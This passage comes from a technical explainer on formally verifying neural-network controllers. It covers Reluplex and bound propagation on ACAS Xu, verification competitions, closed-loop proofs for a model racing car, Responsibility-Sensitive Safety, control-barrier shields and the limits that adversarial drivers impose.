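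If a unit's $z$ stays positive throughout $\mathcal{X}$, its ReLU changes nothing, and if $z$ stays negative, its output is always zero. If every unit falls into one of these two cases, the whole network is linear on $\mathcal{X}$, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can check the property. The problem is hard because of the units whose $z$ can take either sign within $\mathcal{X}$.

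Reluplex is a solver that extends the simplex method to such units. It treats the number entering a ReLU and the number leaving it as separate variables, lets them disagree temporarily, and repairs the disagreements one at a time. Take a network with one input and two units,

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad 0 \leq x \leq 2,$$

and suppose that outputs of 0.8 or more are unsafe. A search in this style might start at $x = 0$, where both units output 0. It raises the first unit's output to 0.8 to make $f$ unsafe. That output now disagrees with $x$, so the solver raises $x$ to 0.8 as well. The second unit receives −0.2 and correctly outputs 0, so $x = 0.8$ is a genuine counterexample.

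Sometimes repairing one unit keeps breaking another. After five repairs to the same unit, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit's $z \geq 0$ and one with $z \leq 0$. For example, to prove that $f$ is never negative, it could split on the second unit. If $x \geq 1$, then $f(x) = x - (x-1) = 1$. If $x \leq 1$, then $f(x) = x$, which is at least 0. The output is never negative in either case, so the property holds for every $x$ in the range.

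### Bounding the output

Bound propagation works in the other direction. Instead of searching for a bad input, it passes a range of inputs through the network and computes a range that must contain every output. In the example, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and 2 and $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first gives

$$[0 - 1,\; 2 - 0] = [-1, 2].$$

The true range is 0 to 1. The estimate is too wide because interval arithmetic ignores that both units receive the same $x$. An output of −1 would require $x$ to be 0 in the first unit and 2 in the second. The bounds are sound, since no output falls outside them, but they can't prove that $f$ is never negative.

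Splitting the input range at $x = 1$ fixes this. For $x$ from 0 to 1, the second unit always outputs 0, so the bounds on $f$ are 0 and 1. For $x$ from 1 to 2, the first unit lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the bounds are 0 and 2. Both lower bounds are 0, so the output is never negative. A *branch-and-bound* verifier repeats this splitting wherever the bounds are too loose.

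Most leading verifiers use tighter bounds than plain intervals, often in the form of straight lines. If a unit's $z$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, then

$$\alpha z \;\leq\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\leq\; \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For the second unit in the example, $z = x - 1$, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, which gives

$$\frac{x}{2} \;\leq\; f(x) \;\leq\; x - \alpha(x-1).$$

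The left side is never below 0. With $\alpha = 1$, the right side is 1, so these lines give the true range without splitting. With $\alpha = 0$, the upper bound is 2. The choice of slope can therefore determine whether a proof succeeds, and the verifier α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes while it splits the problem into cases.

### When the number of cases explodes

Now suppose that a network has $n$ separate inputs, each between 0 and 2, and adds up $n$ copies of the example:

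$$F(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\text{ReLU}(x_i) - \text{ReLU}(x_i - 1)\big].$$

With plain intervals, every unsplit input contributes −1 to the lower bound. If the verifier splits each range at 1, it has to split all $n$ ranges in every branch to prove that $F$ is never negative. That makes $2^n$ cases, or about a thousand for 10 inputs and a billion for 30. If all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network could have either sign, there would be $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

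The straight-line bounds handle this particular sum without any splitting. But Katz and colleagues argue that the general problem is NP-hard, so a verifier that answered every question of this kind quickly could also solve many famous problems for which nobody has found a fast method. They start from one of those problems, 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a small network can check this condition by computing

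$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}\big(1 - (a + (1-b) + c)\big).$$

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all $m$ conditions, so the total can reach $m$ exactly when all the conditions can hold at once.

One loophole remains, because a verifier's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. Setting every variable to 0.5 would make each sum 1.5 and satisfy every condition. The test for intermediate values printed in *Reluplex* lets 0.5 through, but another simple test closes the gap. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the expression

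$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x-1)$$

is 0 only at the two ends, so the verifier can require it to be 0 for every variable.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and real networks are often much easier to verify. The difficulty depends partly on how the network is written. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with more units of uncertain sign, which makes the same property harder to prove.

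### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The table shows six of them, with the total time Reluplex took on the networks for which it reached an answer.

| Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
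| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Slower intruder ahead, flying away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | False | 11 hours |

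Reluplex proved each of the other four properties for the one network it concerned, in between 5 and 50 hours.

The proofs needed far fewer cases than the theoretical maximum. For the first property, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units made it unnecessary to split on the rest.

The two properties were false for different reasons. In the last row of the table, the network's output differed from that of the original lookup table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. In the second row, they decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The verifier had correctly found violations, but the requirement was too strict, and judging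 that still takes someone who understands the aircraft.

Katz and colleagues also looked for observation attacks on one network at five chosen inputs. At one input, changing each of the input's five numbers by at most 0.05 could change the advisory, but changes of at most 0.025 could not. Larger changes took much longer to check. At another input, proving that the advisory would stay the same took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Checking all inputs at once would require the solver to compare two copies of the network, which the researchers managed only for small networks.

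### Larger networks in the 2026 competition

Developers of verifiers compare their tools each year at VNN-COMP, a competition that includes 186 questions about ACAS Xu, each with a limit of 116 seconds. When researchers first tried to verify these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 additional ones (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Eight teams took part the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing.

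α,β-CROWN won in 2026. Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third.

The competition's networks vary enormously in size.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve | Checking safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
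| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Image recognition with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image recognition | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG16 | Image recognition | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The organisers chose these networks, and the tools did not necessarily answer every question about the large ones. Xiaomi's DriveRL, with 5.7 million parameters, falls within this size range. But the size of the input region matters as much as the size of the network. One ACAS Xu property covers distances from 36,000 to 60,760 feet, while the questions about image networks usually involve only tiny changes to a single picture. Some of the VGG16 questions involve changing one pixel. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for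 so small a movement is of almost no use to a developer who needs to know what happens when the robot takes a step.

A verifier can run out of time even on networks trained to make such proofs possible. In tests on six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each. For the worst of the six, it failed on 14 per cent.

Some "safe" verdicts in the competition are not proofs. The tool SobolBox samples inputs and searches for the most extreme outputs, and its developer describes its safe verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. Another tool, NNV, has a mode for larger networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

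### From ACAS Xu to policies trained by reinforcement learning

A verifier's good results on ACAS Xu poorly predict its performance on policies trained by reinforcement learning. Marzari and colleagues found that many verifiers took similar times on an ACAS Xu property but different times on reinforcement-learning tasks. As the number of questions grew, tools based on bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers. The reinforcement-learning tasks were small, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft.

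The survey also compares methods for identifying which inputs are unsafe, a harder problem than determining whether any exist. A developer could use the results to decide where a policy needs more training. On VCAS, another collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters, to map the whole unsafe region. Three approximate methods each found about 90 per cent of it in 0.3 to 12.8 seconds. The survey gives no exact result for the reinforcement-learning tasks, so the time saved by approximation on those tasks is unknown from this comparison. The table gives the share of the unsafe region that each method found and the time it took.

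| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 91%, 12.8 s | 90%, 0.65 s | 91%, 0.3 s |
| Pole balancing | 76%, 32 s | 76%, 2 s | 77%, 4.5 s |
| Spacecraft landing | 75%, 85 s | 77%, 12 s | 76%, 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin, an aircraft-formation task | 79%, 656 s | 85%, 260 s | 90%, 66 s |

The two ProVe methods gain speed by giving up soundness, and up to 0.5 per cent of what they reported was wrong. An error rate this low matters little for debugging. If the network may be attacked, the more serious problem is the part of the unsafe region that a method misses, since an attacker needs only one input from it.

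Policies that act on images are even harder to verify. The network in a standard Atari player has about 21,600 ReLU units, roughly 70 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. In 2022, Lazarus and Kochenderfer wrote that the size of such networks had so far prevented anyone from verifying them. They changed the policy instead of the verifier, training networks whose weights are mostly limited to two values, which makes them simpler to describe to a solver. A version with two extra layers scored nearly as well as the ordinary network in Pong, 18 against 19, and slightly better in Q*bert. A developer who wants proofs may therefore do better to plan for them before training, though a driving policy might lose more performance from such a restriction than an Atari player does.

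### What the proofs leave out

A proof about one advisory can reveal very little about whether two aircraft will collide. In the property with an approaching intruder, the aircraft close at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so a head-on intruder 1,800 feet away arrives in less than a second. Even an immediate strong turn would move the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The proof shows that the network never recommends keeping the present course at that point, but if both aircraft are at the same height, their safety depends mostly on the advisories they followed earlier.

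Showing that the two aircraft stay apart would take a closed-loop proof. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to verifying a much larger network. A proof covering ten decisions by an ACAS Xu network would have to handle 3,000 units, plus a model of how both aircraft move.

The proof covers a hostile intruder for a single decision, because it holds for every position and speed in the stated range regardless of why the intruder is there, but it does not cover what the intruder does next. The lookup table does not address this either. The decision process behind it assigns probabilities to the intruder's movements, so its advice suits an intruder that flies roughly as the model predicts. If an intruding pilot turned to follow the aircraft after every advisory, even a correct copy of the table could give poor advice.

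The proofs also start from the five numbers that the network receives. If the sensors miss the intruder or report it in the wrong place, the network may respond correctly to a situation that doesn't exist. A robustness proof allows for small errors in those numbers, but not for an aircraft that the sensors fail to detect.

When the input is a camera image, even stating the property is difficult, because nobody can write down all the images that show "a car 20 metres ahead" as a list of limits on pixels. One VNN-COMP benchmark gets around this by putting a second network, an image generator, in front of the one that estimates distance. The generator turns a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings into a picture of a car on a road. The verifier then checks whether the estimated distance stays close to the true one for every setting of those five numbers within a small range. This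 makes the property precise, but the result covers only pictures that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, a car with a mattress on its roof.

Finally, most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Two processors running the same network can therefore compute slightly different scores if they add the weighted inputs in different orders, and they may choose different advisories when the top two are nearly tied.

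The verifiers also round numbers in their calculations. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure increases confidence in the results but "does not guarantee soundness". PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

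Rounding has also complicated the competition's scoring. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so the judges could have credited one tool for proving a property and another for "disproving" it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the unsafe set by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this software also rounds, so a borderline case might come out differently elsewhere.

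A developer can guard against this by proving a slightly stronger property, for example that "clear of conflict" always scores worse than the best advisory by at least 0.01, rather than by any amount. The proof then still holds despite rounding, provided that the errors on the aircraft's processor never add up to more than that margin.

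## Proving that a learned driver stays safe over time

The proofs about ACAS Xu cover one advisory at a time, but a proof about a car that steers ten times a second has to track how each decision affects the next. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) attempted such a proof for policies that steer a small racing car, then ran the policies on the real car. Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, these policies were trained with deep reinforcement learning.

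### A model racing car in a hallway

The F1/10, now usually written F1TENTH, is a model car built for an autonomous racing competition. In this study it drove along a hallway with 90-degree right turns. The throttle stayed constant, and each policy controlled only the steering, up to 15 degrees either way. Its only input was a lidar scan, in which each ray gives the distance to the first wall it meets, up to 5 metres. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the policies received 21, 41 or 61 of them.

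The verifier needs equations for the car's motion. With the constants that the researchers measured, these are

$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot v = 1.633\,(2.4 - v), \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v\tan\delta}{0.45}.$$

Here $(x, y)$ is the car's position in metres, $v$ its speed, $\theta$ its heading and $\delta$ the steering angle. A dot marks a rate of change. The speed settles at 2.4 metres per second.

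The verifier also needs a formula for the lidar readings. If a wall is $d$ metres away and a ray meets it at an angle $\varphi$ from the perpendicular, the reading is $d/\cos\varphi$. For a wall 1 metre away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading by about 6 centimetres when $\varphi$ is 60 degrees and by about 36 centimetres when it is 77 degrees. When a ray runs nearly parallel to a wall, a small uncertainty about the car's heading therefore causes a large uncertainty about the reading.

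The property to prove was that the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of the hallway, stays more than 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds. In that time, the car makes 70 decisions and gets through the first turn.

### Following every state the car can reach

Let $g$ be the combined effect of the policy and the car's motion over one step. From a set of starting states $X_0$, the reachable sets are

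$$X_{t+1} = \{\, g(s) : s \in X_t \,\}.$$

The property holds if no state in these sets, or between steps, puts the car too close to a wall. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing the exact sets is generally intractable when the controller is a neural network and the motion is nonlinear. Verifiers instead compute a larger set, $\hat X_{t+1}$, that contains every state reachable from $\hat X_t$, and start the next step from it. Together, these larger sets form a tube around every path the car could take.

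The tube can widen even when the car's possible paths converge. In an invented example, a car is $y$ metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step the policy moves it back by half that distance:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -0.5\,y_t.$$

If the car starts up to 1 metre to either side of the centre, it is within half a metre of the centre after one step. A verifier that uses plain intervals does not track how the policy's response depends on the car's position. It adds the position range $[-1, 1]$ to the response range $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and gets $[-1.5, 1.5]$. After ten steps the car is within a millimetre of the centre, but the estimate extends almost 58 metres to either side.

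Straight-line bounds, which most leading verifiers use for single decisions, keep the link. They are exact here, but a real network's output curves, so each step leaves some error $e$. If the car's motion multiplies existing differences by $L$ at every step, the accumulated error $w$ follows

$$w_{t+1} = L\,w_t + e.$$

With $L = 0.5$, the total error never exceeds $2e$. With $L = 1.1$, an error of 1 millimetre per step grows to about 1.2 metres after 50 steps. In practice $e$ grows too, because straight lines fit a curve less closely over a wider range.

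The hallway's corners also make verification harder. A ray that points near a corner may hit one wall from some states in the set and another wall from the rest, so the verifier has to follow both cases. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

Ivanov and colleagues kept the sets small by cutting the starting strip into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, or as little as 0.1 where the proof failed. They checked each piece with a tool called Verisig. For the 21-ray policies, an average piece took between one and 2.4 hours, so a whole proof took roughly 40 to 115 hours of processor time, although many pieces could be checked at once. About a tenth of that time went to analysing the network, and the rest to analysing the car and its lidar.

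Verisig verified seven of the twelve policies that used 21 rays. Of the other five, four exceeded the time limit and one crashed the software. For the policies that used 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of the 100 pieces for one and failed on another. It could not verify either of the policies that used 61 rays.

### Crashes by verified policies

The researchers tested the twelve 21-ray policies, each trained with either DDPG or TD3, in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one. They ran each policy ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered, then ten times in the unmodified hallway. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the 0.3-metre margin in the proof.

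| Policies (three of each) | Verified | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units per layer | 2 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG, 128 units per layer | 0 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 64 units per layer | 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 128 units per layer | 2 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

In the unmodified hallway, one of the two verified DDPG policies completed none of its ten runs safely, and the other completed two. The unverified policy from the same group completed eight. When a lidar ray bounces off a shiny surface, the reading looks as though there is no wall in that direction. The proofs did not cover these false readings because they assumed that every ray measures the true distance.

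With the surfaces covered, the verified policies were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91 per cent) and the unverified policies in 45 of 50 (90 per cent). These nearly equal rates do not support the strong correlation between verification and safe behaviour that Ivanov and colleagues report. The rates may be close because some of the unverified policies were also safe, but Verisig ran out of time before proving it.

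The researchers reproduced the problem in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn. One verified DDPG policy then stayed safe in only 24 per cent of simulated runs, and one verified TD3 policy in 75 per cent. The researchers could not train a policy that withstood such faults. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) later treated the reflected rays as adversarial noise, so that a proof could allow for them.

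### Closed-loop verification in 2026

Ivanov and colleagues suggested using the structure of the hallway to avoid verifying long runs in one piece. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) similarly analyses each segment of track separately for a simulated F1TENTH car. This makes longer drives easier to analyse, but the car still receives only 21 lidar readings and moves between positions on a grid.

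Developers of closed-loop verifiers compare their tools every year at ARCH-COMP. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, with essentially the same verdicts as the year before (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). No network in the benchmarks had more than 1,000 units or more than 12 inputs. Xiaomi's DriveRL, by comparison, takes the recent motion of up to 96 road users as input.

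One unsolved benchmark is a spacecraft-docking policy trained by reinforcement learning. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit for 40 seconds, and the limit falls as it gets closer to its target. Simulated runs look stable, but the reachable set (the states the spacecraft could enter) "explodes over time" when computed with the tool CORA. There is little room for error, because the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit at the nearest starting point is 0.403. The tool JuliaReach could prove that the spacecraft obeys the limit after the range of starting speeds was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit.

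Frequent decisions also make proofs harder. A policy that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions in the 10-second benchmark. CORA was the only tool that verified this policy, and only after each range of starting values was shrunk to 40 per cent of its original length.

Training can make a policy easier to verify. For a robot that must get around an obstacle, the verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of possible states at once. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) reports that the estimated set of states the drone could reach stayed close enough to its target path with an adversarially trained network, but not with an ordinary one. The drone might still follow the path with the ordinary network, because the estimate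 is larger than the true set.

The result of verification also depends on details of the model. In a pendulum benchmark, three tools modeled the network as updating its command 20 times a second, and they verified the policy. The fourth, immrax, modeled the command as changing continuously, and the same policy violated the requirement in that model.

### Adding another driver

Two of the benchmarks involve other traffic, which behaves in a fixed way. In one, a car with neural cruise control follows a leader that starts 79 to 100 metres ahead. The leader brakes gently, at about 2 metres per second squared, and all four tools proved within four seconds that the follower keeps a safe distance. The proofs do not cover a leader that brakes harder, or one that brakes, accelerates and brakes again.

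In the other, an aircraft receives advice to climb or descend while an intruder flies straight towards it. The pilot can respond to each advisory with up to three accelerations, so ten seconds allow as many as $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences. The benchmark requires safety under all of them, but no tool checked them all in 2026. The three tools that attempted the problem checked a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, and two of them also checked one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. Of four initial descent rates, two were safe with the middle choice and only one with the more dangerous choice. Even that one might not be safe for a pilot who varies the response, because each acceleration affects the advice that follows.

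A proof against an opponent has to cover every such sequence. Let $b_t$ be the other driver's action and $B$ the set of actions that the proof allows. The reachable sets become

$$X_{t+1} = \{\, f(s, \pi_\nu(s), b) : s \in X_t,\; b \in B \,\},$$

where $f$ gives the next state. This includes drivers who react to the policy. Whatever strategy a driver follows, the result is some sequence of actions from $B$, and the sets cover all of them. The feint at the junction is therefore included if both slowing down and accelerating are in $B$.

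However, the sets become much larger. If a leader at 20 metres per second may brake at up to 6 metres per second squared or accelerate at up to 3, its possible positions after three seconds span about 40 metres. Better verification cannot narrow this range, because the leader really could be anywhere in it.

The result also depends heavily on $B$. Suppose that two cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the follower reacts after 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 10 metres while reacting and 33.3 metres while braking. If the leader brakes at $b_f$, the follower needs a gap of at least

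$$10 + 33.3 - \frac{20^2}{2b_f} \text{ metres}.$$

| What the leader does | Leader's stopping distance | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 10 m |
| Brakes at 9 m/s² | 22.2 m | 21.1 m |
| Stops dead | 0 m | 43.3 m |

A car can stop almost instantly if it hits a stationary lorry. A gap of 43.3 metres would protect the car behind it, but in dense traffic other cars would keep moving into that gap. No following gap protects a car from being rammed from the side.

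*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) makes the same point with a car surrounded by others on a motorway. The car can't guarantee that no other car will hit it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. If $B$ includes ramming, the claim that the car never collides is false for every policy, so no verifier can prove it. A proof that excludes ramming from $B$ holds only while other drivers stay within $B$.

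### Assuming that other drivers are reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye accept this limit and make their assumptions explicit. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is meant to guarantee that a car never causes a crash, though others may still crash into it. It starts from five rules that a careful driver would recognise: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

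For a car following another in a single lane, RSS sets a minimum gap of

$$d_{\min} = \max\Big(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\Big).$$

The follower's speed is $v_r$, its reaction time is $\rho$ and its braking rate is $b_r$. The leader's speed is $v_f$, and $b_f$ is the hardest braking the follower has to expect from the leader. The formula also allows for the follower accelerating at up to $a$ before it reacts. The gaps in the table are for $a = 0$. With $a = 2$ metres per second squared, the 21.1-metre gap grows to 24.8 metres.

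When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the follower may take $\rho$ seconds to react. It must then brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. The proof that the follower never hits the leader uses induction. A crash cannot happen while the gap is safe. When the gap first becomes too small, it still equals $d_{\min}$, which is defined to leave enough room for the required response. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small again. Since the proof does not compute successive reachable sets, no error builds up over time.

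The rules also let the car work out its response to each neighbour separately and apply the strictest limit on acceleration, so it doesn't have to analyse many cars together. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up for someone behind it. That requirement could conflict with braking for someone ahead.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a machine-checked proof that a set of rules for following another car is safe. The proof also covers compiled code that checks whether a simulated car obeys the rules. Any policy can run under such rules, however it was trained, so nobody has to verify its network.

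The guarantee depends on the value chosen for $b_f$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the leader brakes harder than $b_f$, and they want regulators to set the value. Suppose $b_f$ is 9 metres per second squared and the follower keeps exactly 21.1 metres away. An attacker whose car can brake at 10 will stop in 20 metres. Although the follower obeys every rule, it needs 43.3 metres to stop and has only 41.1, so it hits the attacker at about 5 metres per second.

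RSS also assumes that the car's own brakes and sensors work as expected. If worn tyres reduce the follower's braking from 6 to 4 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of 37.8 metres instead of 21.1. If the perception software overestimates the distance to the leader, the car will apply the rules to the wrong distance and may follow too closely.

*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a related approach by Matthias Althoff and colleagues. They compute where other road users could go (their reachable sets), but leave out behaviour that would make the other person solely responsible for a crash. The method guarantees that the car will not cause a collision, but only for the next second or two. The reachable sets stay fairly small over such a short time, but the exclusion removes much of what a deliberate attacker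 would do.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively. If everyone met the obligation, there would be no crashes, but an attacker does not intend to. An attacker can also block the car by parking against its front bumper, because RSS forbids a stationary car to set off while the gap ahead is too small.

### Overriding the policy

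A shield is a mechanism that blocks or replaces a policy's unsafe actions while the system is running. One way to build it is with a *control barrier function*, a formula $h(s)$ that is zero or positive only in safe states. The shield lets an action through only if

$$h(s_{t+1}) \geq (1 - \alpha)\,h(s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $h$ starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, however long the car drives.

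Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Let $h$ be the distance to the wall minus the 33.3 metres needed to stop. At 50 metres from the wall, $h$ is 16.7. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the shield requires $h$ to be at least 11.7 after the next step. If a step lasts 0.2 seconds and the policy keeps its speed, $h$ falls to 12.7, so the shield does not intervene. Another step at the same speed would reduce $h$ to 8.7, but the minimum is now 8.9. The shield therefore makes the car brake at about 0.3 metres per second squared, and then harder as it gets closer to the wall.

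This protects the car even if an attacker has fooled the policy, provided the shield itself receives accurate readings. When another driver is present, the condition has to hold for every action in $B$, so the shield needs the same assumptions as RSS. It also needs an accurate model of how the car responds and at least one action that satisfies the condition, which may not exist when another car cuts in 8 metres ahead.

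Finding a suitable $h$ for a car in traffic is difficult, and researchers often train a neural network to represent it, which they then have to verify. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods "shift rather than eliminate" the work of verification. They also note that shields with formal guarantees have mostly run in small problems with a limited number of separate states.

A shield can also make the complete system harder to analyse. Controllers based on barrier functions often solve an optimisation problem at every step, which makes reachable sets slow to compute. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) trains a network to imitate the controller and computes the sets for the network instead. It then enlarges the sets to allow for the difference between the network and the controller.

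### Bounding the probability of a crash

A developer who cannot prove that a crash is impossible may be able to prove that it is unlikely. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this for policies that choose their actions at random. If $E(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, the probability of a failure within $k$ steps is

$$P_k(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P_{k-1}\big(E(s,a)\big).$$

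The probability of failing within the remaining steps is 1 in a failure state, and 0 if no steps remain and the state is safe. There are infinitely many states, so the method groups similar ones. For each group, it finds the lowest and highest probability with which the policy picks each action, then assumes the values within these ranges that make failure most likely. This gives an upper limit on the true probability of failure.

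This limit also becomes looser over time. Suppose the policy makes a fatal choice with probability 0.01 per step, but the method can prove only that the probability is at most 0.03. Over ten steps, the true risk is 9.6 per cent, while the proven limit is 26.3 per cent.

Bacci and Parker's guarantee requires a known, deterministic model of the surroundings and doesn't account for errors in perception. Their model could include some random events, such as actions that fail. Other drivers are harder to include because, although a developer could estimate from recordings how often drivers brake suddenly, an attacker could brake suddenly every time.

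A probabilistic guarantee can hold against every opponent if the randomness comes from the policy itself. In matching pennies, a player who chooses at random with equal odds wins half the time whatever the other player does. But this works only if neither player sees the other's coin before choosing. On the road, an attacker can see which way the car has started to move and respond within a second, so a random choice protects the car only briefly.

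### Policies with memory and policies that interact

All the proofs above concern policies that respond only to their current input. A policy for real traffic also needs memory, for instance to recall a motorcycle that has just disappeared behind a van. It usually stores what it has seen in a list of numbers, the *hidden state* $h$, which it updates at every step. Given an observation $o$, the verifier has to determine whether any hidden state in the feasible set $\mathcal{H}^*$ leads to an unsafe action:

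$$\exists\, h \in \mathcal{H}^* \quad \text{such that} \quad f(h, o) \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

A hidden state is feasible if some real sequence of events could produce it. According to Marzari and colleagues, nobody has a practical way to describe the set of feasible hidden states exactly. If the verifier allows infeasible states, it may report a failure in which the hidden state represents an empty road even though a lorry has been in view for ten seconds. If it considers only the last few observations, it may miss a failure that depends on something earlier. Dividing the hidden states into groups is also impractical for all but small memories. With a memory of 64 numbers, splitting the range of each one in half gives $2^{64}$ groups, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$. Transformers, which process a sequence of past observations, are also hard to verify because they use operations that cannot be split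 into linear pieces as ReLU units can.

An opponent can influence what the policy remembers. For example, another driver might yield several times in a row until the policy treats that car as cooperative, and then accelerate. A proof that covered only the final approach would miss this attack unless it included the hidden state produced by the earlier encounters.

When several learned policies share a road, proving each one safe separately may not be enough. For a team that shares a goal, Marzari and colleagues define a violation as an unsafe action by any one member. Developers can then verify the members separately and in parallel, but their survey does not establish when this is enough to make the team safe. Suppose two cars drive on either side of an empty lane, and each is proven to move only into empty lanes. If both move over at the same moment, they collide even though each has satisfied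 its property.

Opponents change what it means to prove a learned driver safe, because they can deliberately choose harmful actions and nobody can inspect their policies in advance. The developer has to decide what opponents can do and know, and whether a crash they force counts as a failure of the learned driver. Opponents also greatly increase the number of cases to check. If each of two opponents has three possible actions per second, ten seconds allow $3^{20}$ combinations, or about 3.5 billion, before counting different starting positions or what each car remembers.

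## Searching for rare crashes with trained traffic

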